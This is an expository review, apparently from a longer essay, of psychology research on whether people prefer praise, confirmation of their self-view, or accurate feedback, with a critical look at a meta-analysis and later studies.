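A more direct approach is to ask people which kind of feedback they would like. Neiss, Sedikides and colleagues did this in *Self-Evaluation in Naturalistic Context* (2006) with 45 boys aged 13 to 17 in a secure institution for young offenders in the southern United States. Each boy rated how much he wanted different kinds of feedback from teachers, parents, siblings, best friends, girlfriends and psychologists, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 3 (a lot). For parents, the options were to hear that he was a great son, the truth about how good a son he was, how to be a better son, that he was the kind of son he thought he was, that he was a bad son, or nothing at all. In a separate session, he rated how much of each kind he received.

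| Kind of feedback | Wanted | Received |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 2.62 | 2.38 |
| Positive | 2.57 | 2.37 |
| Improving | 2.45 | 2.27 |
| Consistent with his self-view | 2.42 | 2.27 |
| None | 1.65 | 1.62 |
| Negative | 1.32 | 1.43 |

The boys wanted truthful feedback significantly more than consistent feedback, but the other differences among the four most popular kinds were small enough to be due to chance. Self-enhancement did not rank first. The boys also wanted more advice on how to improve than their girlfriends gave them.

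Neiss and colleagues suggest that self-enhancement is strongest when people are gathering information that could threaten them, and weaker when they are calmly saying what they would like. They think the participants in the 1993 experiments were gathering such information. This explanation is doubtful. Gregg and colleagues describe the 1993 setting as neutral, and they also report that a similar survey by Cai and colleagues (2010) had a different result. The American and Chinese students in that survey were also calmly stating their wishes, yet they said they wanted positive feedback more than accurate, improving or confirming feedback.

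The boys' circumstances may explain more. The staff told them that their answers would help a psychologist plan their treatment, which aimed to make them acknowledge their crimes and take responsibility, so they had good reason to say they wanted the truth. The wording may also have made the truth sound welcome, since "how good a son I am" suggests a favourable answer. As in most of the 1993 experiments, the researchers did not measure self-views, so a boy who asked for praise might have wanted flattery or confirmation of what he already believed.

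### What is missing when nobody else is there

People reflecting alone have nobody to impress, so if they still examine their bad traits less rigorously than their good ones, concern for reputation is a less likely explanation than it was for the students who chose the impairing drug. But laboratory reflection is only partly private, because a researcher eventually sees the answers. To encourage frankness, Sedikides and colleagues let students keep the pages on which they had written their reasons, though the students still handed in their ratings.

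Being alone also removes one of the two reasons Swann and colleagues gave for self-verification. The writer has no editor who might overrate her dialogue and later be disappointed. Kwang and Swann add that people may avoid an evaluator who thinks too highly of them because he might later be disappointed and leave, and a very harsh one because he might reject them immediately. Experiments on private reflection could therefore underestimate how much people want confirmation from others, but they could also miss the fear of rejection that sometimes makes people with negative self-views prefer praise.

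Of the three motives, self-assessment may be at the greatest disadvantage when people reflect alone. The students who wrote about their honesty and kindness were mostly going over things they already remembered. A friend or an editor can tell the writer something she doesn't know, and can disagree with her. If she wants the truth about her dialogue, she has good reason to send it to the editor instead of questioning herself further. Her lack of interest in diagnostic questions when she is alone is therefore weak evidence that she would avoid a diagnostic opinion from someone else.

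## Why do people enjoy praise that they do not believe?

Suppose the editor replies that the dialogue is the best part of the story. The writer, who has long thought her dialogue bad, may be cheerful all afternoon and still conclude that the editor can't have read it carefully. Psychologists have explained this by arguing that enjoying praise takes less thought than deciding whether to believe it. She only has to notice that the remark is favourable to enjoy it, but to decide whether it is true, she has to compare it with what she already believes about her writing.

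In a 1975 review, the psychologist J. S. Shrauger suggested that it is normal for people who think badly of themselves to enjoy praise they do not believe. Experimenters had disagreed about whether such people prefer praise or criticism, and Shrauger noticed that the answer tended to depend on what an experiment measured. People tended to be pleased by positive feedback and disappointed by negative feedback, whatever they thought of themselves, as self-enhancement predicts. But they tended to remember feedback better, and judge it more accurate, when it matched their view of themselves. If Shrauger was right, people who think badly of themselves find criticism convincing but still dislike hearing it.

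The studies in the review could not establish this, because each measured only feelings or only beliefs. The difference could have come from anything else that varied between the studies (Swann et al., 1987). Two later attempts to measure both also had problems. McFarlin and Blascovich (1981) asked people which future results they would prefer, instead of giving them feedback and asking how they felt. Moreland and Sweeney (1984) measured students' feelings and beliefs about a real exam result, and found that students with low self-esteem generally thought good results described them better. But they counted everyone in the lower half of their sample as having low self-esteem. Swann and colleagues point out that most college students think fairly well of themselves, so some of that lower half may have had positive self-views. For those students, a good result would also have matched how they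 saw themselves.

### Feelings and beliefs in one experiment

For the 1987 experiment, Swann and colleagues recruited 106 students whose social self-esteem was in the top or bottom fifth of a large sample. They told the students that the study was about first impressions based only on how people look and move. Each student read aloud extracts from Desmond Morris's *The Naked Ape* while an evaluator supposedly watched through a soundproof one-way mirror. Five minutes later, the experimenter brought in a handwritten evaluation prepared in advance. Some students read that they seemed socially confident and at ease with people they didn't know well, while others read that they seemed uncomfortable, anxious and doubtful of their social competence.

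The students then completed two sets of questionnaires. One measured their cognitive reactions, meaning their beliefs about how accurate the feedback was, how well the evaluator could judge people, and how much anyone can learn by watching a speech. The other measured their affective reactions, meaning how they felt, with a checklist of adjectives for depression, anxiety and hostility. The order of the two sets varied between students. The researchers also asked how much the students liked the evaluator.

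The table gives the main averages, with mood scored so that higher numbers mean a better mood. The last two columns give E and V, the effects of enhancement and verification, calculated as in the invented example of the writers. The scales have different lengths, so E and V can be compared only within a row.

| Reaction (range of scale) | Positive self-view, praise | Positive self-view, criticism | Negative self-view, praise | Negative self-view, criticism | E | V |
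|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of feedback (5–45) | 32.45 | 10.50 | 20.62 | 29.22 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
| Competence of evaluator (4–36) | 26.29 | 12.11 | 18.19 | 22.47 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| Mood (0–89) | 67.09 | 55.05 | 59.85 | 51.97 | 10.0 | 2.1 |
| Liking for evaluator (2–18) | 12.90 | 7.00 | 12.92 | 10.07 | 4.4 | 1.5 |

Students with a negative self-view thought the criticism was more accurate than the praise and its author more competent, but they felt worse after reading it. The researchers called this conflict the cognitive-affective crossfire. The verification effect was more than twice as large as the enhancement effect in the accuracy ratings, but in the mood scores it was small enough to be due to chance.

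Praise still had some advantage in the accuracy ratings. Swann and colleagues suggest that this was because the criticism was harsher than most of the students who received it thought they deserved. These students were in the bottom fifth of the sample for self-esteem, but their average score was 46, just below the scale's midpoint of 48. Students with positive self-views averaged 70 out of 80, so praise matched their self-views much more closely than criticism matched the low scorers'.

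The order of the questionnaires affected students' feelings but not their beliefs. When students reported their mood first, those who had read praise scored 14.7 points higher than those who had read criticism. When they answered the questions about accuracy and competence first, the gap was only 5.0 points and could have been chance. Feelings may fade within minutes, or judging the feedback may weaken them, and the design doesn't show which. The questions probably didn't weaken feelings by making students notice a conflict between their feelings and beliefs, because the effect also appeared among students with positive self-views, who had no such conflict.

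Swann and colleagues proposed that two partly independent mental systems produce the two kinds of reaction. An affective system reacts quickly to threats and distinguishes little more than good from bad. A cognitive system classifies the feedback, compares it with relevant facts about oneself from memory, and accepts it if they agree. This takes longer, but the resulting belief lasts. They thought the cognitive system could also override a feeling, as when a flight attendant calms her anger at a drunk passenger by imagining that he has just lost his wife.

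### Liking the person who praises you

To check whether the reactions fell into two groups, the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which measures tend to rise and fall together. The belief measures formed one factor and the mood measures another, and the two were only weakly correlated (0.24, ignoring the sign). This is reasonable support for the distinction, but the question formats may have contributed to the split. Students rated their beliefs on nine-point scales and reported their mood on a checklist, and answers in the same format often resemble each other.

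Liking for the evaluator was the only measure that belonged to both factors. Its loading, which shows how closely it is related to a factor, was 0.49 on the belief factor and 0.34 on the feeling factor, again ignoring the sign. This makes sense, because we can like someone both for saying something pleasant and for understanding us. Earlier researchers often measured people's reactions to feedback by how much they liked the evaluator, which may be one reason their results were so hard to reconcile.

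Students with a negative self-view found praise much less accurate than confident students did, but they liked the evaluator who gave it just as much (12.92 versus 12.90). The groups differed only in how they felt about a critic, whom the confident students liked much less. So self-verification appeared in this measure only as a greater tolerance of criticism among students with negative self-views. Praise that people don't believe can evidently make them like the person who gives it as much as praise they do believe, at least when it comes from a stranger and for a few minutes.

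### Choosing in a hurry and choosing with time to think

Choosing to spend time with a stranger who praises you may have more consequences than liking him. If people enjoy praise at once but take longer to decide whether they believe it, those with negative self-views should choose an admirer when rushed and a critic when they have time to think. Swann and several colleagues tested this in 1990, and *The Saboteur Within* (Ashokkumar and Swann, 2020) describes two versions of the test. In the first, people who had to choose quickly between two evaluators picked the favourable one, whatever they thought of themselves. When they had more time, people with negative self-views picked the unfavourable one. In the second, rehearsing a phone number while choosing had the same effect as being rushed. People rehearsing the number could still tell praise from criticism, but apparently could not compare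 either with their self-view.

In another experiment, from 1992, participants spoke their thoughts into a tape recorder while they chose between a favourable evaluator and a critical one. People with negative self-views were often drawn to the favourable evaluator at first and then became wary. One said that the praise sounded good but might not be correct, and that the critic "seems to know more about me". People can't always report their reasons correctly, but these participants gave theirs while choosing, not afterwards, and their comments fit the results of the experiments on haste.

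When people are rushed, their beliefs about feedback can follow valence, which complicates the idea that feelings follow valence and beliefs follow consistency. Hixon and Swann gave women either 10 or 45 seconds to read a favourable and an unfavourable evaluation of themselves, then asked them to rate the accuracy of both from −5 to +5. With 10 seconds, women with negative self-views rated the praise at 2.18 and the criticism at −0.91. With 45 seconds, their rating of the praise barely changed, at 2.25, but their rating of the criticism rose to 1.17, and the difference between the two was no longer reliable.

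A person's response to feedback may therefore depend on whether she has already compared it with her self-view. Questions about accuracy, unlike questions about mood, prompt that comparison, which would explain why the 1987 experiment found such a clear division between answers to the two. But a hurried person may answer a question about accuracy as if it were about pleasantness.

People with negative self-views do not always favour a critic more when they have longer to think. Hixon and Swann asked 40 men with such views how much they would like a 15- to 20-minute chat with each of two students who had evaluated them, one favourably and one unfavourably. Men who had 10 seconds to decide preferred the admirer by 1.46 points on a ten-point scale. Those who had 45 seconds showed almost no preference (0.15), but those who had three minutes preferred the admirer by 1.64. The researchers had predicted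 this because they expected men with enough time to realize that being misjudged in a short chat hardly matters. In a companion study with more at stake, people who thought for longer leaned further towards the critic, but the difference was not reliable.

*The Search for Beauty and Truth* (Swann and Schroeder, 1995) turned these results into a theory with three phases. People are first drawn to feedback because it is favourable. If they have the motivation and mental capacity, they then compare it with their view of themselves and, if they are unsure of that view, with other standards such as the person they would like to be. Finally, they may weigh the costs and benefits of accepting it. The third phase can explain why the men who had three minutes preferred the admirer about as strongly as those who had ten seconds. It also makes the theory harder to refute, since a preference for praise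 could come from either the first phase or the third. To tell which, an experimenter has to vary how long people think, as Hixon and Swann did.

### Best and worst attributes

The experiments on haste compared people who saw themselves differently. Swann and colleagues showed in 1989 that the same person can welcome praise about one attribute and criticism about another. The women in their study ranked their best attribute first and then asked unfavourable questions about their worst. Because these women expected answers from a computer, the researchers repeated the study with 48 pairs of college roommates, who expected answers from each other, and found the same pattern.

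In the paper's last study, students met in groups of four strangers, introduced themselves, and then received invented ratings, supposedly from the other three. One rater praised the student's best attribute, one praised the student's worst attribute, and one criticized the worst attribute exactly as severely as the student did. The students then chose whose company they preferred, comparing two raters at a time. The researchers analysed the results of 26 students, all of whom had rated their best attribute clearly positively and their worst clearly negatively.

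Of the 26 students, 22 preferred the person who praised their best attribute to the one who criticized their worst. Both raters agreed with the student's self-view, so verification can't explain the preference, and self-enhancement is the most likely explanation. The same number preferred praise of their best attribute to equally flattering praise of their worst, which suggests that they wanted the praise to be believable. When the choice was between praise and criticism of their worst attribute, 16 chose the critic. Only this last comparison set the two motives directly against each other, but its result was the weakest of the three and fell slightly short of statistical significance.

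Most people therefore seem to want praise they can believe, and have to choose between pleasure and belief only when the feedback is about a weakness they are convinced they have. In the study with the computer, 29% of the women rated even their worst attribute above average. When the researchers included these women, the average number of favourable and unfavourable questions about the worst attribute was the same. For a mildly negative self-view, the two motives may roughly cancel out.

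### Believing criticism without wanting to

It is tempting to read the accuracy ratings from 1987 as evidence that people with negative self-views wanted confirmation. But a person can find criticism convincing without wanting it to be true. Suppose the writer gives herself a 10% chance of being good at dialogue. She thinks the editor is equally likely to be careful, in which case his verdict is right 90% of the time, or careless, in which case it is no better than a coin toss. By Bayes' rule, she should revise her opinion of both the editor and herself:

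| Writer's initial belief that she is good | Verdict | Belief that the editor is careful | New belief that she is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Praise | 26% | 21% |
| 10% | Criticism | 62% | 5% |
| 90% | Praise | 62% | 95% |
| 90% | Criticism | 26% | 79% |

The third column follows the same pattern as the accuracy and competence ratings. The writer trusts the editor more when he agrees with her view of herself, and a writer with the opposite self-view trusts him more when he gives the opposite verdict. Both can reach this conclusion from what they already know, without any wish for self-verification. They would likewise doubt a stranger who told them a time that disagreed with three clocks.

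The students in the 1987 experiment may even have been right about themselves. Two observers watched the speeches and rated the students with positive self-views as more sociable and confident than the others (averages of 95.9 and 85.1). The invented criticism was therefore probably somewhat truer of the students who found it convincing.

The last column of the table shows a different pattern, in which praise raises both writers' opinions of themselves and criticism lowers them. For each writer, the estimate of her own ability is 16 percentage points higher after praise than after criticism. The less confident writer doubts the editor's competence, but his praise still doubles her estimate. So feedback that seems inaccurate can change a self-view, provided the person gives it some credence.

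Jussim, Yen and Aiello found both patterns in *Self-Consistency, self-enhancement, and accuracy in reactions to feedback*. People with low self-esteem considered negative feedback on their anagram test more accurate and took more responsibility for it, while people with high self-esteem did the same with positive feedback. But both groups evaluated themselves and predicted their next performance more optimistically after good feedback than after bad, and people with high self-esteem were more optimistic whichever feedback they received. The researchers interpret this as a mixture of consistency and a concern for accuracy, which is what the Bayesian example produces.

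In these results, people's beliefs about the feedback depend mostly on whether it matches their self-view, but their later beliefs about themselves also depend on the feedback itself, so "beliefs follow consistency" is too broad. The change in self-beliefs could reflect a wish for accuracy, but someone who wants to think well of herself would also be more optimistic after praise. Adding a group that receives no feedback could separate these explanations, because a self-enhancer should raise her opinion of herself after praise more than she lowers it after equally credible criticism.

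Choosing criticism is better evidence of a wish for verification than rating it accurate, because people can believe criticism without seeking it out. Even so, a person might choose a critic because he seems perceptive, as the comment on the tape suggests, and hope to learn from him. The women who asked the computer about their worst attribute can't have done so because they thought it a better judge, since the same computer would have answered all their questions. They might have wanted to know what to improve, though.

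### Does the body enjoy praise too?

The other half of Shrauger's proposal, that people's feelings depend on whether feedback is positive or negative, rests mostly on what people say they feel. People may say praise pleases them because they think it should, or may not notice that it makes them uneasy. Ayduk, Gyurak and colleagues, in *Consistency over flattery*, therefore measured reactions that are harder to control. In experiments at Berkeley and Harvard, 151 students gave a five-minute speech in a simulated job interview. Thirty seconds in, the two interviewers began either smiling and nodding or frowning and shaking their heads. A minute later they interrupted to say either that the student was doing well or that the student should be much clearer. They kept smiling or frowning during the question session that followed.

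As usual, the students reported feeling worse after criticism than after praise, and their self-esteem made almost no difference to the size of the effect. But during the questions, blood pressure tended to rise more after criticism than after praise in students with high self-esteem, and the opposite in those with low self-esteem. Neither tendency was significant alone, but the difference between them was.

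At Berkeley, coders who watched silent videos of the speeches judged that students with high self-esteem looked much unhappier after criticism than after praise. Students with low self-esteem looked about the same after either. At Harvard, the students made collages after the interview. Six professional artists judged that those with low self-esteem made more creative collages if the interviewers had criticized rather than praised them. Ayduk and colleagues suggest that dealing with feedback that contradicts one's self-view is tiring, which leaves less energy for other work.

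This is evidence that people with low self-esteem get less out of praise than they report, but it doesn't show that they secretly dislike it. The researchers acknowledge that blood pressure responds to how people appraise a situation as well as to emotion. A student who doesn't believe the praise may be on her guard during the questions because she expects the interviewers to discover that it is wrong. In *The Saboteur Within*, Ashokkumar and Swann describe people with negative self-views as "galvanized" by criticism, but the experiments found only that their blood pressure rose less.

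It is also unclear whether many of these students had negative self-views. Average self-esteem was 5.21 out of 6 at Berkeley and 4.77 at Harvard. The researchers illustrate low self-esteem with a score one standard deviation below average, which is about 4.3 at Berkeley and 3.9 at Harvard, still above the midpoint of 3.5. The feedback was also about speaking clearly and coming across well, whereas the questionnaire measured general self-esteem. Both problems probably made a verification effect harder to find, so they are not good reasons to dismiss the one that appeared, but they make it risky to apply the results to people who are sure they speak badly.

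Ayduk and colleagues think their results show that an unconscious comparison with one's self-view can be quick. The timing doesn't establish this, because the coders rated the rest of the speech, which lasted over three minutes, and the blood pressure readings came even later. On the other hand, the students were giving a speech to two frowning interviewers, which we might expect to prevent the comparison if rehearsing a phone number can.

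Even the feelings people report do not always match whether feedback is positive or negative. Ashokkumar and Swann describe a 2005 study by Wood and colleagues in which people with high self-esteem were happy about a success, while people with low self-esteem reported feeling anxious, apparently because it surprised them. They also describe work by Kille and colleagues (2017) on compliments from romantic partners. People with low self-esteem enjoyed a compliment as much as anyone else if they thought about it concretely, as a remark about something they had done. They enjoyed it less if they thought about its broader meaning, which would lead them to compare it with their view of themselves. The writer can be delighted to hear that a line of her dialogue made the editor laugh, and become uncomfortable only when she asks herself whether this makes her good at dialogue.

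## Which motive is strongest when the studies are pooled?

Single experiments can favour either motive, depending on who takes part and what the experimenter measures. Kwang and Swann therefore pooled the critical tests they could find. They did so partly to check a claim they attribute to defenders of self-enhancement, that the wish for favourable feedback is strong enough to override the wishes for confirmation and accuracy.

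They cite Sedikides and Gregg (2008), *Self-Enhancement*, as a recent source of this claim. However, Sedikides and Gregg decline to say whether self-enhancement outranks other motives, though they do call it a cornerstone of human psychology, argue that it is universal, and give reasons for doubting both of its rivals.

Sedikides and Gregg's argument about self-assessment depends on a distinction between candid and tactical self-enhancement. A writer self-enhances candidly if she shows her story to a friend who likes everything, and tactically if she shows it to a strict editor so that she can improve and later take justified pride in her work. They compare the tactical kind to working up an appetite before a meal. On this account, Trope's students may have chosen diagnostic tests for the sake of their future self-esteem. As for self-verification, people with negative self-views may choose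 critics because they think they have no right to believe praise, although they would dearly like to.

The argument about tactics is hard to test because almost any choice fits the theory if choosing flattery counts as candid self-enhancement and refusing it as tactical self-enhancement. The argument about belief is easier to test, since it implies that people will stop preferring criticism once they have good reason to believe praise.

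### What Kwang and Swann counted

Kwang and Swann searched databases and earlier reviews, and asked other researchers for studies they had missed. They included a study only if it measured people's self-views and reported enough data to calculate both effects. After a first analysis they excluded more studies, such as those that recruited only people with negative self-views.

They converted each study's results into two correlations, which can range from −1 to 1. The enhancement correlation measures the main effect of valence, and the verification correlation measures the interaction between valence and self-view. They then averaged the correlations, giving larger studies more weight.

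| Type of response | Studies | People | Enhancement | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 38 | 3,974 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Feelings | 25 | 4,112 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Feedback seeking | 19 | 1,624 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Relationship quality, high risk of rejection | 10 | 1,529 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Relationship quality, low risk of rejection | 5 | 862 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

The first two rows agree with Shrauger's review and the 1987 crossfire experiment, but each combines different measures. Verification leads in the first row mainly because of studies of attribution, which measured whether people put a success or failure down to themselves or to circumstances (0.27 versus 0.14 for enhancement). For the perceived accuracy of feedback, the two effects are almost equal, at 0.33 and 0.31. Among the measures of feeling, enhancement has a much larger effect than verification on general mood (0.31 versus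 0.05) but about the same effect on attraction to the evaluator (0.34 versus 0.35).

The result for feedback seeking also depends on how it was measured. Enhancement was stronger when people rated how much they wanted each kind of feedback (0.41 versus 0.27), but verification was stronger when they had to choose which feedback to see (0.32 versus 0.11, going by the individual studies). The article's text also gives the enhancement figure for choices as 0.18.

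Kwang and Swann conclude that neither motive dominates. They even question whether the results for feelings support self-enhancement. People may enjoy praise because it usually comes before something else they want, such as a job or a friend, rather than because it improves their view of themselves.

### What the correlations mean for individuals

If the correlation between valence and mood is 0.29, a randomly chosen praised person will be in a better mood than a randomly chosen criticized person about 67% of the time. If praise had no effect, the figure would be 50%. This assumes that the two groups are the same size and that their scores follow bell curves of the same width. On the same assumptions, the verification correlation of 0.13 means that a person whose feedback matched her self-view will feel better than one whose feedback did not about 57% of the time. For feedback seeking, the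 figures are about 63% for enhancement and 64% for verification. These effects are modest, and a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in what people seek.

People can care what they hear and still produce the near tie in feedback seeking. As in the invented example of the writers, the two motives roughly cancel out only in people with negative self-views, and only on average. If ten writers think badly of their dialogue, and five strongly want praise while five want criticism just as strongly, their average preference is zero, although all ten care which they get.

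Averaging can also hide opposite preferences within one person. The women studied by Swann, Pelham and Krull, for example, preferred praise of their best attribute and criticism of their worst. Hoplock, Stinson and colleagues (2018), in *Self-esteem, epistemic needs, and responses to social feedback*, found that people with lower self-esteem who had just received positive feedback wanted negative feedback as much as further positive feedback. In another of the experiments, such people felt that they did not deserve the positive feedback, so they seem to have been ambivalent rather than indifferent.

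### When criticism might mean rejection

The largest reversal in the table is between the two groups of relationship studies. Kwang and Swann reason that a person can't get confirmation from a partner who has left. Dating partners can leave easily, so criticism from them is alarming even when it is true. A husband who agrees that his wife is bad at sport is much less threatening. Kwang and Swann therefore classed all dating studies as high in rejection risk, along with studies of marriage that asked about a spouse's overall worth or about qualities such as warmth. They classed the other marriage studies as low in risk.

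Dating and married couples differ in many other ways, so the most useful evidence comes from two studies by Neff and Karney (2005), which measured overall and specific self-views in the same marriages. Couples were somewhat more likely to stay together if spouses agreed with each other's specific self-views (correlations of 0.14 and 0.17). Agreement about overall worth was almost unrelated to staying together (0.03 and −0.06). This fits the theory, although neither study measured fear of rejection.

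Rudich and Vallacher (1999) tested the idea more directly by asking 50 people to choose an evaluator when the critical one also seemed likely to reject them. The enhancement effect was 0.60 and the verification effect was −0.62. The negative verification effect means that people with negative self-views preferred the favourable evaluator more strongly than other people did. Swann and colleagues had found little evidence for this compensatory pattern elsewhere.

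Kwang and Swann left this study out of the final average for feedback seeking because it did not separate criticism from rejection. That is reasonable, but it determines which motive has the higher average. With the study's 50 people included, the averages would be 0.23 for enhancement and 0.22 for verification.

### How reliable are the averages?

Swann, who developed self-verification theory, made the final exclusions with Kwang after a first analysis of the data. They published the results with and without the excluded studies, so readers can check the effect. Most exclusions changed little, and some favoured enhancement, whose average for feedback seeking rose from 0.19 to 0.22. The exception is relationships with a low risk of rejection, where the average for enhancement fell from 0.15 to 0.05 and the average for verification rose from 0.17 to 0.19. Most of this change came from dropping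 one study of 265 people with an enhancement effect of 0.65. Its researchers asked people whether they thought their partners agreed with their self-views, instead of asking the partners.

The statistical tests are a more serious problem. Kwang and Swann report that verification was significantly stronger than enhancement in feedback seeking, but their test treats the 1,624 participants as the units of analysis. The results varied widely between studies, with verification stronger in ten, enhancement in eight, and neither in one. To judge whether a new study would favour verification, we should treat the 19 studies as the units. The difference between the two effects had a standard deviation of 0.25, so the standard error of the average difference is about 0.25 / √19, or 0.06. The reported difference of 0.03 is half that and could easily be due to chance. The same method gives differences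 of about three standard errors for beliefs and for feelings, so those results are much more secure.

The article appears to contain a mistake about perceived accuracy. It reports that enhancement was significantly stronger on this measure, but its final averages put verification slightly ahead. The test has 1,831 degrees of freedom, which for this kind of test is one less than the number of people. The accuracy studies had 1,832 participants before exclusions and 1,148 afterwards, so the test almost certainly used the earlier sample, in which enhancement averaged 0.27 and verification 0.20. Neither motive has a clear lead in the final sample.

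Many of the effects are exactly zero, which suggests that some results were recorded as zero because they were not statistically significant. For example, the 1987 crossfire experiment has a verification effect of 0.00 for feelings, although its published averages show a small effect. In feedback seeking, six of the 19 enhancement effects are exactly zero, compared with only one verification effect. If some of those six were actually small and positive, the average for enhancement is too low.

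The article also has a category for behaviour towards other people, such as arguing with feedback. Only one study in this category was left after the exclusions, an experiment with 24 people by Swann and Hill (1982). Its verification effect was 0.47 and its enhancement effect was zero, but Kwang and Swann say that one study is not enough for a conclusion. The excluded studies mostly measured persistence at a task, and people could have persisted either because they enjoyed their feedback or because they wanted to disprove it.

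The pooled averages leave out self-assessment because there were far fewer studies of it, so they can't show whether people want the truth more than praise or confirmation. Some of the apparent preference for self-verifying feedback may be a preference for feedback that seems credible.

### Tests since 2010

*Says Who* (2022) tested that last possibility in two preregistered studies. The 342 adults learned that their feedback came from either a student or an experienced psychologist. They preferred feedback that matched their self-view only when it came from the student. When it came from the psychologist, the preference disappeared in one study and may have reversed in the other. This fits the explanation that people often choose confirmation because they find it credible, and it supports Sedikides and Gregg's doubts about whether self-verification is a separate motive.

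*Robust preferences for information that violates one's self-perception* reports five more preregistered studies, with 266 participants in all, that appear to contradict both theories. In the first, 58 Israeli psychology students answered questionnaires about their traits and received invented scores. They could then give up part of a small bonus to influence which questionnaires they would take again. On a scale from −100 (avoid) to 100 (retake), they gave an average of 17 to questionnaires that had contradicted their self-view and −16 to those that had confirmed it. They were keenest to retake the ones that had rated them lower than they rated themselves.

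People may want to retake a test that underrated them to correct the score, which would serve both enhancement and verification. To rule this out, the researchers asked 50 other students to choose between seeing a score from an algorithm and seeing the rating they had already given themselves. The students chose the algorithm's score 89% of the time when both options paid the same, and 74% of the time when the algorithm's score paid less. This is good evidence of curiosity, but the students already knew their own ratings, so the study doesn't show that they would prefer an algorithm that disagreed with them to one that agreed.

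The students' beliefs in these studies were more conventional. In the second study, they gave scores that matched their self-view an average accuracy rating of about 93 out of 100, compared with about 47 for scores that were too flattering and about 38 for scores that were too critical. Verification had a much larger effect than enhancement, but the researchers reminded students of their own rating just before showing them each score, which made the comparison easy.

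*Beyond the Positivity Bias* (García-Arch et al., 2024) also found that the match between feedback and self-view mattered most. The study varied this match independently of whether the feedback was positive or negative. In both cases, the 30 students tended to incorporate feedback that agreed with their self-views and dismiss feedback that did not. Recordings of the brain's electrical activity showed an early response to whether feedback matched the self-view, but not to whether it was positive or negative. This counts against the idea that people notice whether feedback is pleasant before they compare it with what they believe, although the sample was small.

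Feelings may depend on self-views a little more than the 1987 experiment suggested. In *How negative self-views may interfere with building positive relationships* (2024), people with more negative self-views were in a lower mood after positive feedback than other people. The effect was small, which fits the average of 0.13 that Kwang and Swann calculated.

*Exploring asymmetries in self-concept change after discrepant feedback* (Brotzeller and Gollwitzer, 2024) found that people's self-views changed more when feedback on their performance was worse than their opinion of themselves than when it was better. If people were trying only to think well of themselves, they should do the reverse. But people who start with a high opinion of themselves have more room to move down than up, and they may find criticism more informative because they hear it less often.

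### Is self-enhancement weaker in East Asia?

A motive could be strong in the United States, where researchers have done many of these experiments, and weak elsewhere. The psychologist Steven Heine and his colleagues have argued that East Asians self-enhance less than Westerners do, and in some respects not at all. Sedikides and Gregg accept some of the evidence, agreeing that East Asians describe themselves more negatively, compare themselves with others less favourably, and are less inclined to take credit for success and blame circumstances for failure.

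They reply that people everywhere rate themselves above average on the traits that matter most in their culture or to them personally. They suggest that East Asians enhance themselves more tactically and more in private, and care more about not looking bad than about looking good. In *Where Is the Evidence for Pancultural Self-Enhancement?*, Heine (2005) argued that many studies contradict the finding about important traits, and that the experiment behind it had not measured self-enhancement.

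Modesty complicates the comparison, because someone may think well of herself without saying so. Sedikides, Lowell Gaertner and Huajian Cai wrote in 2015 that East Asians report more modesty and lower self-esteem than Westerners, but the difference in self-esteem disappears after a statistical adjustment for modesty. They also reported that East Asians enhance themselves in competitive settings and play themselves down in cooperative ones. Indirect measures, which don't ask people to praise themselves, show similarly high self-esteem in both groups.

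The indirect measures are more convincing than the adjustment for modesty. If some people describe themselves as modest because they really think less of themselves, the adjustment removes part of the difference the researchers want to measure. But high self-esteem is still a self-view, and it doesn't show how much a person wants to raise or protect that view.

Most of this evidence also can't distinguish enhancement from verification. In the invented example of writers who want only verification, praise was rated above criticism on average only because 70% of the writers had positive self-views. If only half had positive self-views, the difference in ratings would vanish, though the writers' motives would be the same. A smaller preference for praise in Japan than in the United States could therefore reflect a difference in self-views rather than in what people want. Kwang and Swann similarly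 criticize studies used by both sides of the cultural dispute for not measuring self-views. Their own analysis doesn't provide the missing comparison between cultures, because they used only the American participants from a cross-cultural study by Brown and colleagues (2009).

Evidence from Latin America suggests that interdependence, or defining oneself by one's relationships with others, can't by itself explain why people in East Asian countries such as Japan and China might self-enhance less. The common explanation is that people there see themselves as more interdependent, which makes standing out less attractive. But Salvador et al. (2025), in *Self-enhancement in Latin America*, found that people in Ecuador enhanced themselves more when prompted to think of themselves as interdependent than when prompted to think of themselves as independent. European Americans did not show this pattern.

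## What makes people switch from one motive to another?

The pooled averages combine people in very different situations. Writers, for example, may differ in whether they think they can correct their bad dialogue or were born without a talent for it, and in whether they are still deciding to write a play or have already promised the script to a theatre. Haste and the risk of rejection both make praise more attractive, and psychologists have looked for other conditions that change what people want to hear.

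### Whether the attribute can change

People find bad news about themselves less painful and more useful when they can do something about it. In 1995 David Dunning tested whether this affects the information they look for. He used integrative orientation, the supposed ability that Trope and Brickman had described to their students twenty years earlier, and varied how far participants thought people could change it (its modifiability). Dauenheimer and colleagues report that participants who thought the ability was changeable sought accurate information, while those who thought it was both fixed and important sought flattering information.

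Dunning varied the belief himself, so it probably caused the difference. But his participants can hardly have had a firm opinion of how much integrative orientation they had, so we can learn little about self-verification from the experiment.

Dauenheimer and colleagues studied a real trait and measured all three motives at once. They chose assertiveness from a list of ten traits because students in a pilot study were most evenly split on whether they had it and whether they could change it. In the main experiment, 144 volunteers rated how assertive they were and how changeable the trait was, each from 0 to 10, before taking the sham test. The researchers counted ratings up to 5 as low and 7 or more as high. The table shows how the volunteers reacted to their invented results.

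| Reaction | Self-view | Trait fixed, good result | Trait fixed, bad result | Trait changeable, good result | Trait changeable, bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | Unassertive | 1.88 | −0.20 | 1.83 | 0.65 |
| Mood | Assertive | 1.95 | 0.43 | 1.94 | 0.93 |
| Perceived accuracy (1–7) | Unassertive | 3.03 | 4.25 | about 4.5 | about 3.6 |
| Perceived accuracy (1–7) | Assertive | 5.78 | 1.92 | about 5.8 | about 2.1 |

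The approximate figures follow from the published averages if the groups were the same size, as they nearly were.

A good result pleased everyone about equally. A bad result left people who thought assertiveness was fixed in a worse mood than people who thought it could change (an average of 0.12, against 0.79). The researchers had predicted this, because people who think they can't change expect to be stuck with a bad result, while the others can hope to improve.

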